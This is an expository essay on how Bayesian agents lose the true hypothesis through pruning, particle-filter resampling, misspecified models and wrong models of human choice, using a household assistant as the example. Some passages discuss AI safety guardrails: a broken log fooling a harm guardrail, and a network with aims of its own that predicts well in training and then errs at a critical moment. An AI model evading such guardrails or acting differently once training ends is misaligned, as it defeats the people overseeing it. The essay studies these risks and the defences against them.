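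Suppose the log breaks, so that no entry appears when the assistant throws out the watch and upsets the user. Under Distress, the log is a faithful record, so this blank might have a probability of 0.02. Complaint predicts what the log will actually show, and might give the blank a probability of 0.98. A single blank then divides the odds of Distress against Complaint by 49. The bound on losing the truth no longer applies, because Distress no longer gives the correct probabilities for the observations.

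Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α will probably keep both twins in the working set until the first failure. If Distress also counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. A weighted average of the hypotheses' harm estimates might not lead it to do so, because with Distress at a weight of 0.01 and Complaint at 0.99, certain harm under Distress raises the average by only 0.01.

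This protection may not last beyond the first few failures. If Distress starts at 0.01 and α is 0.00001, two blanks push it out of the working set. Repairing the log doesn't bring it back, because the twins then make the same predictions again and their relative weights don't change. Setting a hypothesis aside helps only if later evidence can distinguish it from its rivals.

### A single network keeps no list

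All three designs assume that the agent has many hypotheses and knows their weights. Most current AI systems are neural networks, and developers train each one by adjusting it in small steps until its outputs fit the data. Sceptics object that this produces something like the single hypothesis with the most weight. They worry most about a network that has aims of its own and predicts well throughout training, then makes a false prediction at a critical moment. If an agent had the true hypothesis in its working set, the predictions would differ at that moment and the agent would ask for help, but a single network has no other prediction to compare with its own.

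One approach is to train several networks from different random starting points and use them as the working set. But networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Another approach is to teach one network when to decline to predict. Developers could generate many artificial worlds, reward the network for accurate predictions in them, penalize it for overconfident ones, and give it a score of zero for declining. To score well, the network would have to recognize when plausible hypotheses conflict. This ability should carry over to the real world if the real world resembles a random draw from the artificial ones, which is the realizability assumption again. Sceptics doubt that training on artificial worlds could produce a network useful in the real one, and expect that a network with access to real data could tell when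 training is over.

Defenders also argue, plausibly, that any capable predictor must weigh rival explanations internally, for example to work out what an ambiguous request means. But the network might still give the true explanation arbitrarily little weight. So might a forecasting system in which a language model revises a written summary of evidence and a probability after each search, because nothing forces the revisions to follow Bayes' rule.

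### Training a network to give the average

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is trying to build a network that approximates the posterior directly. It calls the design Scientist AI. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) describes the aim as honest predictions from a system with no goals of its own.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) earlier proposed a guardrail that uses an idea similar to a working set. The guardrail estimates the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. It can also reject questions whose premise has a probability near zero, because the probability of harm given an impossible premise is undefined.

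In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) avoid using a working set. They propose training one network, the Predictor, to answer each question with the full posterior's probability, averaged over every hypothesis. This probability should be easier to approximate than a working set. The 2024 guardrail paper noted that finding the working set is much harder than estimating the posterior alone.

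For difficult questions, a second model called the Explainer suggests statements that bear on the answer. If the question is whether the user would mind losing a watch, the Explainer might suggest "the watch belonged to the user's grandfather". Suppose the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.3, and gives a probability of 0.9 that the user would mind if it is true and 0.02 if it is false. The answer is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.284. The system repeats this with other sets of statements and averages the results, but it can miss a possibility that the Explainer never suggests.

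The new guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold. This threshold is also called α, but it doesn't determine membership of a working set. The same comparison can apply to actions. Suppose keeping the watch does harm with probability 0.0001, while throwing it out does harm with probability 0.9 under Keepsakes and 0.0001 under the other hypotheses. If Keepsakes has probability 0.001, throwing out the watch makes harm ten times as likely and raises the log-odds by 2.3, so a threshold of 1 blocks it. If the risk were instead 1% both for keeping the watch and for throwing it out under the other hypotheses, the increase would be only about 0.09 and the guardrail would allow it. Averaged risk can therefore still reflect an unlikely hypothesis enough to block an action, but only when the ordinary risk is low.

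The 2026 paper also addresses the worry about a single network. To cause a serious disaster, the Predictor would usually have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. Training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, so nothing directly pushes it towards such a pattern. By the paper's theorem, the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most R × C, where R is the largest share of dangerous networks, before training, in any group of networks with about the same error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share.

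The paper illustrates how small R might be with the hypothetical example of a mental-health chatbot's guardrail that must misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If 1% of networks make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, one network in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all 10,000. The theorem does not assume independence, and mistakes within one network are often related. For example, a Predictor that gave Keepsakes too little weight would underestimate the harm of throwing out every heirloom in the house. No one can yet calculate R or C for a real network.

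The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's predictions. If the data have left Keepsakes with too little weight, a perfect Predictor will reproduce that error, and the error won't count as dangerous under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues require at least one of the hypotheses to be a correct model of the world. They consider this plausible because a hypothesis can be any computer program. They rely on safety margins and withholding answers to deal with differences between the network and the exact posterior.

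The design involves training the Predictor from scratch on data that separates established facts from claims people have made. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, reports that doing this at full scale would be expensive and that LawZero has raised about $35 million.

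## Losing hypotheses through sampling

An agent can lose the true hypothesis even without a pruning rule. When there are too many hypotheses to store, the agent may keep a random sample of them and use each hypothesis's share of the sample as its weight. A hypothesis missing from the sample then has a weight of zero, which Bayes' rule can't raise.

The usual method is the particle filter, which statisticians also call sequential Monte Carlo. Robots use it to work out where they are. In its basic form, it has four steps:

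1. Draw N hypotheses at random from the prior, allowing repeats. Each draw is a particle.
2. After an observation, multiply each particle's weight by its likelihood.
3. Draw N new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, again allowing repeats, and give each a weight of 1/N.
4. Return to step 2 for the next observation.

Step 3 is called resampling. Bagnell and Fouhey (2012), in *Particle Filters and SIR*, compare it to throwing N darts at a board on which each particle has a strip with width proportional to its weight. Without resampling, almost all the weight ends up on a few particles, and the agent spends most of its computation on hypotheses it considers very unlikely. Like pruning, resampling avoids this waste, by replacing those hypotheses with copies of likelier ones.

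### The arithmetic of disappearing

Suppose Keepsakes has a weight of 0.001 and the filter draws 1,000 particles. On average, it draws one copy of Keepsakes. But each draw has a 0.999 probability of missing it, so the probability that all 1,000 miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. One resampling of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses removes about 368 of them, even though no observation has counted against any of them.

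The hypotheses that survive face the same risk the next time the filter resamples. If it keeps resampling while the data are uninformative, the chance that Keepsakes has disappeared grows with each round.

| Resamplings | Chance that Keepsakes is gone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 100 | 98% |

All 1,000 particles eventually become copies of one hypothesis, after about 2,000 resamplings on average. Resampling doesn't change a hypothesis's expected share of the particles, and its final share is either 0 or 1, so the chance that Keepsakes is the one left equals its starting weight, 0.001.

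*Probabilistic Robotics* (Thrun, Burgard and Fox, 2005) describes a robot that has no sensors and never moves. The robot can't learn anything about its position, yet its particle filter ends up assigning all probability to a single position. Bagnell and Fouhey give a similar case in which a robot stands still in one of two identical rooms. After 100 steps, the filter assigns all probability to one room, although it has received no new information.

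An agent that prunes below a threshold doesn't have this problem, because uninformative data leave its weights unchanged. Lowering the threshold also reduces its risk of losing the true hypothesis, whereas a particle filter needs more particles to reduce that risk. In the earlier example where Keepsakes has 999 similar rivals, an agent with a fixed threshold of 0.00001 loses Keepsakes 1 time in 256. A filter that resamples after every object loses it slightly more than half the time with 1,000 particles, mostly in the first draw, and roughly 7% of the time with 10,000. N equally weighted particles can't represent a weight below 1/N, so the filter would need at least 100,000 particles to represent a weight as small as the threshold.

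A robot that tracks its own position has some protection because its filter moves every particle a little at random before each update, so new positions keep appearing. The user's values may not change, in which case no new guesses about them appear. In *Goal inference with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters* (2025), which infers an agent's intent from its movements, each particle keeps the same guess about the intent until resampling discards it. According to *Advanced Simulation Methods*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, a fixed number of particles can track a changing state indefinitely under suitable conditions, but the error bounds for the state's whole path typically grow exponentially with time. After enough resampling, all the particles share the same starting point, much as they would all share one fixed hypothesis.

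### Resampling less often, and less randomly

The simplest defence is to resample only when the weights have become very unequal. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals N, the number of particles, when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. *Particle Filter Made Simple* (2025) gives a common rule of resampling when the effective sample size falls below N/2.

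Suppose one particle out of 1,000 is a copy of Keepsakes and the rest are rivals that give a rescue a probability of 0.2. After two rescues the effective sample size is 821, so the filter updates the weights without resampling. After the third it falls to 222, so the filter resamples. By then Keepsakes has a weight of 0.06, so it gets about 60 copies and is practically certain to survive.

The rule works less well when the rivals also make different predictions from each other. Suppose the first observation is about folded towels, and 100 of the rivals give it ten times the probability that all the other hypotheses do. The effective sample size falls to 331 and the filter resamples. Keepsakes has a weight of about 0.0005 and a 59% chance of disappearing, because of evidence that has nothing to do with old objects.

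The effective sample size can't be used to detect a missing hypothesis, because it depends only on the particles' weights. Resampling sets every weight to 1/N, which returns the effective sample size to its maximum even if all the particles are identical. Chopin (2002), in *A sequential particle filter method for static models*, warns that resampling "artificially conceals impoverishment" and proposes merging identical particles into one with their combined weight before measuring how unequal the weights are.

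Thrun, Burgard and Fox advise against resampling when the true state is known to be fixed. A filter that follows this advice applies Bayes' rule to a random part of the list. A hypothesis in the first sample can't then disappear, but Keepsakes still has a 37% chance of never getting in. The agent also gives up the computational savings that resampling was meant to provide.

Another defence, low-variance resampling, makes each resampling less random. It throws one dart at random and places the rest at intervals of 1/N from it, so any particle whose strip is at least 1/N wide is certain to be hit. With 1,000 particles of equal weight, none disappears, and the robot without sensors stays as uncertain as it should be. A particle with a narrower strip can still be missed by chance. In the towel example, Keepsakes disappears with probability 47% instead of 59%.

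Stratified resampling first sorts the particles into groups, then gives each group places in the new sample in proportion to its total weight. Thrun, Burgard and Fox say this tends to work well when a robot is tracking several distinct hypotheses. It doesn't help much if the true hypothesis is in a group whose total weight is too small for one place.

### Moves that create new particles

Unlike these methods, the one Gilks and Berzuini (2001) proposed in *Following a moving target* can bring back a hypothesis that has already disappeared. After resampling, the filter may change each particle into a different hypothesis, using a random step that leaves the correct posterior unchanged. *RESAMPLE-MOVE Filtering with Cross-Model Jumps*, a chapter they published the same year, applies the method to quantities that stay fixed, which ordinary filters handle badly.

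A common choice is a Metropolis step. The filter proposes a new hypothesis and compares its prior weight times its likelihood with that of the old one. If the new product is larger, the filter accepts the change. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. (This version assumes that a proposal is as likely in one direction as in the other.)

Suppose the first household's assistant uses such a filter, has lost Keepsakes, and considers changing a copy of Order into Keepsakes. The prior was 0.001 for Keepsakes and 0.6 for Order. After three rescues, the ratio is 0.001 × 4³ ÷ 0.6, so the filter accepts the change with a probability of about 11%. After ten rescues, the ratio is about 1,700, so the filter always accepts the change.

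To calculate this ratio, the filter needs the likelihood of Keepsakes for everything the user has done so far. Chopin therefore calls the move the most computationally demanding step. With 1,000 particles and 10,000 past observations, one round of moves can take ten million likelihood calculations, and the assistant has to store all those observations.

The filter must also be able to propose the missing hypothesis. If its moves only adjust how much clutter an Order user tolerates, it will never propose Keepsakes. Chopin points out that very small moves are misleading, because the filter accepts nearly all of them and fills up with particles that are technically different but almost identical. Chopin prefers proposals that depend little on the particle's current value, and draws them from a normal distribution fitted to the particles. In Chopin's tests, filters with more than 10,000 particles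 never degenerated, even on a model with 14 unknown parameters. But a distribution fitted to the surviving particles gives little probability to hypotheses unlike any of them, which may include a lost account of someone's values.

As a last resort, a filter can add a few random particles after each resampling. Thrun, Burgard and Fox say that this reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, and that it makes the posterior incorrect.

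### Giving more particles to costly hypotheses

A particle filter can also account for the harm of losing track of a hypothesis, which none of the five pruning rules does. *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters* (Thrun, Langford and Verma, 2001) describes a filter that draws particles in proportion to posterior weight times risk, where risk is an estimate of that harm. If overlooking Keepsakes is 50 times as harmful as overlooking its rivals, a weight of 0.001 gives it about 48 of 1,000 particles, and resampling is almost certain to keep it.

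The researchers tested the risk-sensitive filter on data from a robot in a home for elderly people, where some areas were off limits because the robot might hurt someone. After the experimenters made the robot lose track of its position, a planner that relied on the most likely position broke the limits 96 times on average with an ordinary filter and 57 times with the risk-sensitive one. In a simulation of a rover with rare wheel faults, the ordinary filter still made errors with 100,000 particles, while the risk-sensitive filter made almost none with 1,000. The researchers had tuned the costs for the rover by hand. A designer who could do that for Keepsakes would already know that sentimental objects matter. As in Pascal's mugging, a hypothesis with large enough stakes would receive nearly all the particles.

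### Language models that propose the hypotheses

Since 2025, several groups have used language models to write the hypotheses, so a designer doesn't have to list them in advance. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called thought-tracing, in which a language model reads a story and writes four hypotheses about what a character is thinking. After each action, the model updates the hypotheses and rates how likely the action was under each one, on a six-point scale from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program resamples the hypotheses if the effective sample size is low, and the model paraphrases them if they become too similar.

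With only four particles, the program can easily lose the true hypothesis when it resamples. Suppose four hypotheses start with equal weights, and an action has a probability of 0.9 under one false hypothesis and 0.1 under the other three, including the true one. The true hypothesis then has a weight of about 0.083, and if the program resamples, it has a 71% chance of disappearing. Paraphrasing the remaining hypotheses doesn't bring it back, since a paraphrase is the kind of tiny move that Chopin warned about. A later update might restore it, because the model is given the whole story so far when it rewrites a hypothesis.

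Kim and colleagues measured how accurately models answered questions about the stories, not how often the right hypothesis was lost. Thought-tracing raised GPT-4o's score on one set of stories from 59.5% to 76%. On stories about a person searching a house, it helped all four of the 2024 models tested answer questions about the person's beliefs. But their accuracy on questions about the person's goal fell when they answered directly from the trace. If the person kept coming across an object, the models often guessed that the person was looking for it, although someone who sees an object and keeps searching probably wants something else. In such cases, the right hypothesis may never have been among the four hypotheses.

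Other systems keep more hypotheses or replace lost ones. *Language and Experience* (2025) keeps 20 candidate theories of how a game works and revises them using Metropolis steps and language-guided proposals. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), the particles are guesses about the hidden state of an environment. When these guesses fit the observations too poorly, the program draws new ones, replays the recorded actions through them, and favours those that fit.

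*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. A language model suggests goals, such as opening the oven, and the robot weights each goal by how well the person's movements match what the robot would do to achieve it. The program collects suggestions until it estimates that the next one has at least a 95% chance of repeating an earlier one, then drops every goal that came up only once.

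This estimate is based on what the language model tends to suggest, which may differ from what the person wants. If the program stops after 40 suggestions, a goal that the model suggests 1% of the time has about a 94% chance of appearing at most once and therefore being left out. The goal may still be added later, because the model keeps generating new sets of goals during the task. The robot also never gives one goal a weight above 0.95, and if the person's movements point away from every goal on the list, it stops helping and leaves the person in control.

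In a study with 12 participants, the robot predicted goals more accurately than an earlier system that commits to one guess, and 11 participants preferred it to the three alternatives. Fu and colleagues measured how often the robot inferred the right goal, but not whether its errors occurred because the right goal was missing from the list or because it was listed with too little weight.

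## What happens when no hypothesis on the list is true

If the right goal is missing from an agent's list, Bayes' rule still leads the agent to favour some goal on the list. The weights have to sum to 1, so when every hypothesis fits badly, most of the weight goes to the one that fits least badly. The agent can still delete the best hypothesis it has, and the bounds that protect a true hypothesis don't apply to it.

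### The nearest hypothesis

Statisticians measure how far a hypothesis is from the truth by its relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let P(x) be the probability with which an observation x really occurs, and Q(x) the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The relative entropy is

D(P‖Q) = sum over all x of P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

It is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the hypothesis rules out something that actually happens. For a fair coin and a hypothesis that gives heads a probability of 0.4, it is

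0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) = 0.0204

so the hypothesis falls behind the truth by about 2% per flip. After 1,000 flips, it has typically given the actual sequence about 700 million times less probability than the truth did.

When an agent compares two hypotheses, A and B, each observation changes the log odds of A to B by D(P‖B) − D(P‖A) on average, where P is the true distribution and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If A is nearer to the truth by this measure, the odds in its favour tend to grow exponentially. Berk showed in 1966 that the weight usually gathers on the nearest hypotheses, and Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the result in 2006 to much larger families of hypotheses, under extra conditions. For a finite list and independent observations from a single source, the law of large numbers is enough to prove it. Bengio and colleagues note that the combined weight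 of the nearest hypotheses then approaches 1.

The nearest hypothesis isn't always the most useful one, because relative entropy weights each kind of observation by how often it occurs, regardless of how much is at stake. Suppose the household assistant's user leaves a cup out on half of all nights and rescues 80% of old objects. Order is right about the cups but gives a rescue a probability of only 0.2. Keepsakes is right about rescues, but the designer also included a prediction about cups, which gives a cup left out a probability of 0.3. Keepsakes has a relative entropy of 0.087 for each night's cup, and Order has a relative entropy of 0.83 for each old object.

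If the assistant throws out one old object every 20 nights, Keepsakes loses 1.74 over that time and Order loses 0.83. The odds in favour of Order therefore grow by a factor of about 2.5 with each old object. If the two start with equal weights, the weight of Keepsakes typically falls below one in a million after about 15 objects. The assistant is then almost certain of Order, which is right about cups but wrong about heirlooms.

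### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

When two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, these results establish only that their combined weight approaches 1. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) shows how the weight divides between them, using a fair coin and two hypotheses that give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6. Both have a relative entropy of 0.0204, so the flips provide no evidence that either is better.

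Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a random walk that moves up or down by 0.405 with equal probability. Such a walk takes k² steps on average to get k steps from where it began. The probability of one of the hypotheses falls below one in a million when heads and tails differ by 35, since 1.5³⁵ is about 1.5 million. This takes 35², or 1,225, flips on average.

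Before the first flip, the agent gives heads a probability of 0.5, the average of 0.4 and 0.6, which is the true value. If it deletes one of the hypotheses, it predicts 0.4 or 0.6 from then on instead.

More data makes the problem worse. Yang and Zhu calculate that one of the two hypotheses has over 99% of the weight in 73% of datasets with 1,000 flips, and in 99% of datasets with a million. If one of the hypotheses were true, the chance that its weight would ever fall below one in a million would be at most 2 in a million, by Ville's inequality. With a fair coin, each hypothesis's weight is certain to fall that low eventually if the agent keeps both, because a symmetric random walk reaches every level.

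A user who rescues exactly half of all old objects behaves like a fair coin. Suppose a million assistants serve users like this, and each assistant considers only two hypotheses: that its user rescues an old object with probability 0.4, or with probability 0.6. If the assistants delete any hypothesis whose probability falls to one in a million, about half of them end up certain that their user mostly wants old things kept, and the rest end up certain of the opposite.

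### Confidence before reliability

Biologists who use Bayes' rule to infer evolutionary trees from DNA often get probabilities close to 100%. The first such calculation, in the 1990s, gave a tree of the great apes a probability of 0.9999 from 739 DNA positions. That tree was plausible, but in other analyses, changing the assumed model of how DNA evolves produces strong support for conflicting trees from the same data. Yang and Zhu wanted to explain this problem, and they suggest that the competing models are often about equally wrong, as in the coin example.

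The problem can occur even when one hypothesis is closer to the truth than the other. If the hypotheses are 0.42 and 0.6, their relative entropies are 0.0130 and 0.0204, so 0.42 is closer and eventually gets nearly all the weight. But after 1,000 flips, 0.6 has more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of datasets. The chance of this error is above 1% for every number of flips from 36 to 11,611. The error occurs only when the two hypotheses are wrong in opposite directions. When Yang and Zhu compared 0.4 with 0.42, the weight correctly went to 0.42.

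Underestimating noise can also make an agent too confident in a false hypothesis. Yang and Zhu consider an unbiased balance and two false hypotheses, one that it reads too low by some unknown amount and one that it reads too high. If the agent knows how noisy the measurements are, the weight of each hypothesis is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1, so one of them exceeds 99% in 2% of large datasets. If the agent assumes a third of the real standard deviation, their formula gives 44% instead. An agent that treats ten rescues in one afternoon as independent makes a similar mistake.

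### A list on which the best hypothesis never wins

In the comparison of 0.42 with 0.6, the agent comes to favor the better hypothesis after enough flips, but with an infinite list it may never do so. Grünwald and Langford prove this in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004; longer version 2007) for classification, where an agent learns to predict a yes-or-no label from an example's features.

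A classifier outputs only yes or no, so it has to be given probabilities before Bayes' rule can apply to it. A simple way is to assume that it errs at the same rate on every example. In Grünwald and Langford's construction, this assumption is false for most of the list. One good classifier errs on, say, 20% of examples, and infinitely many bad ones each err on 30%. The bad classifiers are all right on the 40% of examples that are easy, and on the hard 60% each is right with probability one half, independently of the others.

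After 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard, the chance that a given bad classifier has made no mistakes is 1 in 2⁶⁰⁰. But the list is infinite, so probably at least one of roughly the first 2⁶⁰⁰ bad classifiers has made none. If prior weight declines slowly along the list, about in proportion to 1/k for the kth classifier, this lucky classifier has a prior of around 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. The good classifier has made about 200 mistakes, and a hypothesis with a 20% error rate gives such a record a probability of about 2⁻⁷²². The lucky classifier therefore ends up with roughly 2¹²² times as much weight as the good one, even if the good one started with most of the prior.

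The agent keeps making mistakes on about 30% of new examples, however many it has already seen, because by the time the lucky classifier begins to make mistakes, another one further down the list has made none. By choosing different error rates, Grünwald and Langford get a larger gap, with the best classifier wrong on 20% of examples and the agent wrong on almost 36%.

The data contain enough information to find the good classifier. Grünwald and Langford prove that a different rule finds classifiers whose error rates approach the lowest on the list. The rule adds a penalty for low prior weight to each classifier's observed error rate and picks the classifier with the lowest total. The penalty shrinks as examples accumulate.

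When the list is countably infinite and the truth is not on it, the weight of the nearest hypothesis can go to zero. This happens in a version of Grünwald and Langford's construction that uses one fixed error rate for all classifiers, where the good classifier is the nearest hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues suggest that their result about nearest hypotheses still holds for such lists, but this example shows that it needs extra conditions.

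### Regression with uneven noise

The classification example is contrived because it uses infinitely many classifiers that guess independently. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) looked for the same failure in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics.

The agent in their main experiment had to predict a number Y from up to 50 input variables. It considered 51 models, which used the first 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 50 inputs, with a prior that favoured the smaller ones. All of them assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. In reality, a coin toss decided which of two kinds of data point the agent saw:

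- On an ordinary point, Y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1/20.
- On an easy point, Y and all the inputs were exactly zero, with no noise.

The nearest hypothesis in relative entropy used four inputs, had exactly the right coefficients, and gave the smallest possible squared error. The list therefore contained a good predictor despite the false assumption about noise, and an agent that settled on the nearest hypothesis would have done very well.

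Over 30 runs, however, the agent shifted its weight to larger and larger models as data arrived. According to the longer 2014 version by Grünwald and van Ommen, its squared error up to 100 data points was about three times the best achievable. The agent also underestimated its own errors. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 inputs than with 50. In a comparison without easy points, where the noise assumption was correct, the agent did well with either number of inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen expect that with unlimited inputs and easy points the agent would never recover, but they haven't proved it.

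The easy points cause trouble even though they lie exactly where the best hypothesis predicts. The agent predicts with an average over its hypotheses, and an average can fit the data better than any single hypothesis in it. For example, the two wrong coin hypotheses had a correct average. In the regression problem, the large models make nearly the same prediction when all the inputs are zero and different predictions elsewhere, so their average has a narrow spread at the easy points and a wider one at the others. This resembles the real pattern of noise, which no single hypothesis on the list can represent.

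Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because the average encodes the data in fewer bits than the best single hypothesis does. A forecaster that gives the data more probability can encode them in fewer bits. This is good enough for an agent that only needs to assign high probability to what happens. But the hypotheses in the average have poor coefficients, so the agent's estimate of Y is poor too.

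Hypercompression also reduces the weight of the best hypothesis, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis loses weight whenever the average predicts an observation better than it does. In one run, after about 90 data points, the average had given the data more than e³⁰ (about 10 trillion) times the probability that the best hypothesis had. That hypothesis's weight (strictly its density, since the coefficients vary continuously) had fallen by the same factor.

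If the best hypothesis had been true, a fall that deep would have had a probability of at most one in 10 trillion. It is the same event as the gambler turning $1 into $10 trillion on fair bets. Such a deep fall is strong evidence that the list or the prior is wrong, and tests of fit can use it.

### How far these failures reach

Even a true hypothesis can fail to accumulate weight if the space of hypotheses is large enough. Diaconis and Freedman's well-known 1986 examples involve uncountably many hypotheses, and the problem lies in the prior, which gives the truth itself no weight and very little to the hypotheses close to it. In Grünwald and Langford's example, the best hypothesis can start with any weight below 1, even 0.99, and still lose. A true hypothesis on a countable list would not lose if it started with that much weight.

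In fairness to Bayes' rule, these failures require special conditions. Grünwald and Langford's agent recovers if its list of classifiers is finite or simple enough. Their proof also depends on how slowly the prior declines. With a prior that declines in proportion to 1/k² instead of 1/k, the proof still establishes a failure when the best classifier's error rate is low enough, but not when it is 20%. They also concede that statisticians have mostly used this way of adding probabilities on classifiers with numerical outputs, whereas theirs answer only yes or no.

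The regression failure is more robust. It persisted with several other priors, and a weaker form occurred when the easy points were close to zero rather than exactly zero. A prior recommended in the statistical literature worked well with 50% easy points but failed at a slightly higher share. Several standard alternatives to Bayes' rule for choosing a model, including cross-validation, also did badly. Grünwald and van Ommen report that De Heide later found similar overfitting in daily temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution data from London. Neither dataset was designed to make Bayes' rule fail, though two datasets are limited evidence.

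A different reply is that the trouble comes from listing a few separate hypotheses. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, a 2024 post on a Columbia statistics blog, says that statisticians are usually happy with ordinary Bayesian updating for continuous parameters. It also points out that the line between discrete and continuous is not sharp, because a discrete list can be embedded in a continuous space and a continuous space can be cut into pieces. The reply works in the coin example, because an agent that considers every bias from 0.4 to 0.6 has the true one in its range and will converge on it.

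Allowing a continuous range of hypotheses doesn't work for regression, where the coefficients were already continuous. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that the list must be convex, meaning that every average of hypotheses on the list is also on the list. An average then can't beat the best single hypothesis, because the average is itself on the list. For ordinary regression, this would require adding every mixture of bell curves as a possible noise distribution, which they consider impractical. Grünwald and Langford note that in classification the nearest mixture may make more mistakes than the best single classifier, so even a convex list might not lead to the best decisions.

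A household assistant with four hypotheses is not at risk of failing forever in the way Grünwald and Langford describe, but it could still become confident too early, as in the coin and balance examples. That matters more if the assistant can't revise its conclusion later.

### A temporary lead becomes permanent

An agent that keeps all its hypotheses recovers from many of these failures. The odds between 0.4 and 0.6 follow a random walk that keeps returning to even, 0.42 eventually overtakes 0.6, and the regression agent finds the right four inputs. If the agent deletes hypotheses, it is stuck with whichever one is ahead when the other falls below the threshold.

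The table shows what happens with a fair coin when two hypotheses start with equal weights. The last column gives the bound from Ville's inequality for a true hypothesis.

| Deletion threshold | Average flips until 0.4 or 0.6 is deleted | Chance of deleting 0.42 and keeping 0.6 | Chance of deleting a true hypothesis, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 144 | 37% | 2% |
| 0.00001 | 841 | 21% | 0.002% |
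| One in a million | 1,225 | 17% | 0.0002% |
| One in a billion | 2,704 | 9% | 0.0000002% |

For a true hypothesis, lowering the threshold by a factor of ten million lowers the limit on the risk of deletion by the same factor. For the better of two wrong hypotheses, the same change reduces the risk only from 37% to 9%. To reduce it to 1%, the designer would need a threshold of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, whereas 0.005 would be low enough if the hypothesis were true. If the two hypotheses are equally wrong, a lower threshold only postpones the deletion.

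The regression agent would also do worse with deletion. Suppose it deleted any hypothesis whose posterior-to-prior ratio fell below 0.01, a rule that would drop a true hypothesis at most 1% of the time. By the 90th data point in the run with hypercompression, the best hypothesis's ratio was about 100 billion times smaller than that threshold, so the agent would have deleted it. Grünwald and van Ommen propose a remedy called SafeBayes, which slows the update to make such falls less likely.

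Deletion can do even more harm when the data don't come from a constant source. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to infra-Bayesianism (in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions), describes a coin that lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. An agent that assumes a constant, unknown bias never settles on a good prediction. At the end of each run, it gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that is about to stop coming up.

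Suppose an agent watching this coin has just two hypotheses, which give heads probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. After 63 flips it has seen 21 heads and 42 tails, so the 2/3 hypothesis is about two million times less likely than the other. An agent with a threshold of one in a million has already deleted it. The next 64 flips are all heads. If the agent had kept the 2/3 hypothesis, it would now be about nine trillion times as likely as the other.

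From then on, the agent that deleted the hypothesis expects tails throughout every run of heads. An agent that kept both hypotheses switches to the better one about a third of the way through each run. It is still confidently wrong until it switches, and each of these periods lasts twice as long as the one before because the runs keep doubling in length.

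## How a wrong model of human choice removes the right values

An agent can also discard the right values even when they are among its hypotheses and the person behaves consistently. It learns about values only from what the person does, which it interprets using a model of how people choose. If that model is wrong, the agent assigns the wrong probabilities to the right values, and the bounds on discarding a true hypothesis no longer apply.

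### Rational and noisily rational people

In the simplest model of human choice, people always pick the option they value most. Suppose the household assistant also does the shopping and has two hypotheses about what the user values in snacks: Health, which makes fruit the better choice, and Treats, which makes sweets the better choice. Health is correct, but the user usually orders when tired and picks sweets 60% of the time.

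If the assistant assumes that users are perfectly rational, the first order of sweets eliminates Health, just as a single cup left out overnight eliminated Order in the earlier example. A much more disciplined user would only delay the elimination, because even someone who slips in 1% of choices has a 63% chance of slipping at least once in the first hundred.

Most researchers therefore assume Boltzmann rationality, also called the noisily rational model:

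probability of an option = e^(β × value of that option) ÷ (sum of e^(β × value) over all the options)

The number β measures how reliably people choose what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect rationality. If one option is worth 1 and the other 0, a β of 2.2 means people pick the better one 90% of the time. Chatbot developers commonly use the two-option version of this formula to learn from people's comparisons of pairs of answers.

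Serious mistakes are rare in this model, so a single lapse is strong evidence against values the person holds strongly. Suppose that under Health, fruit is worth 3 more than sweets instead of 1 more. With β still at 2.2, an order of sweets has a probability of about 0.0014 under Health. One such order lowers the weight of Health from 0.5 to about 0.0015.

A high β doesn't ensure that the agent learns the right goal either. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if an action is among the best under two goals, seeing it once can leave the agent uncertain about the true goal, however rational it assumes the person is. Suppose an apple is the only best snack under Health, while under a third hypothesis, Thrift, an apple and a cereal bar are equally good. A perfectly rational person then picks the apple with probability 1 under Health and one half under Thrift. If the two hypotheses start with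 equal weights, seeing the person pick an apple raises the probability of Health only to two thirds.

### Sixteen snacks

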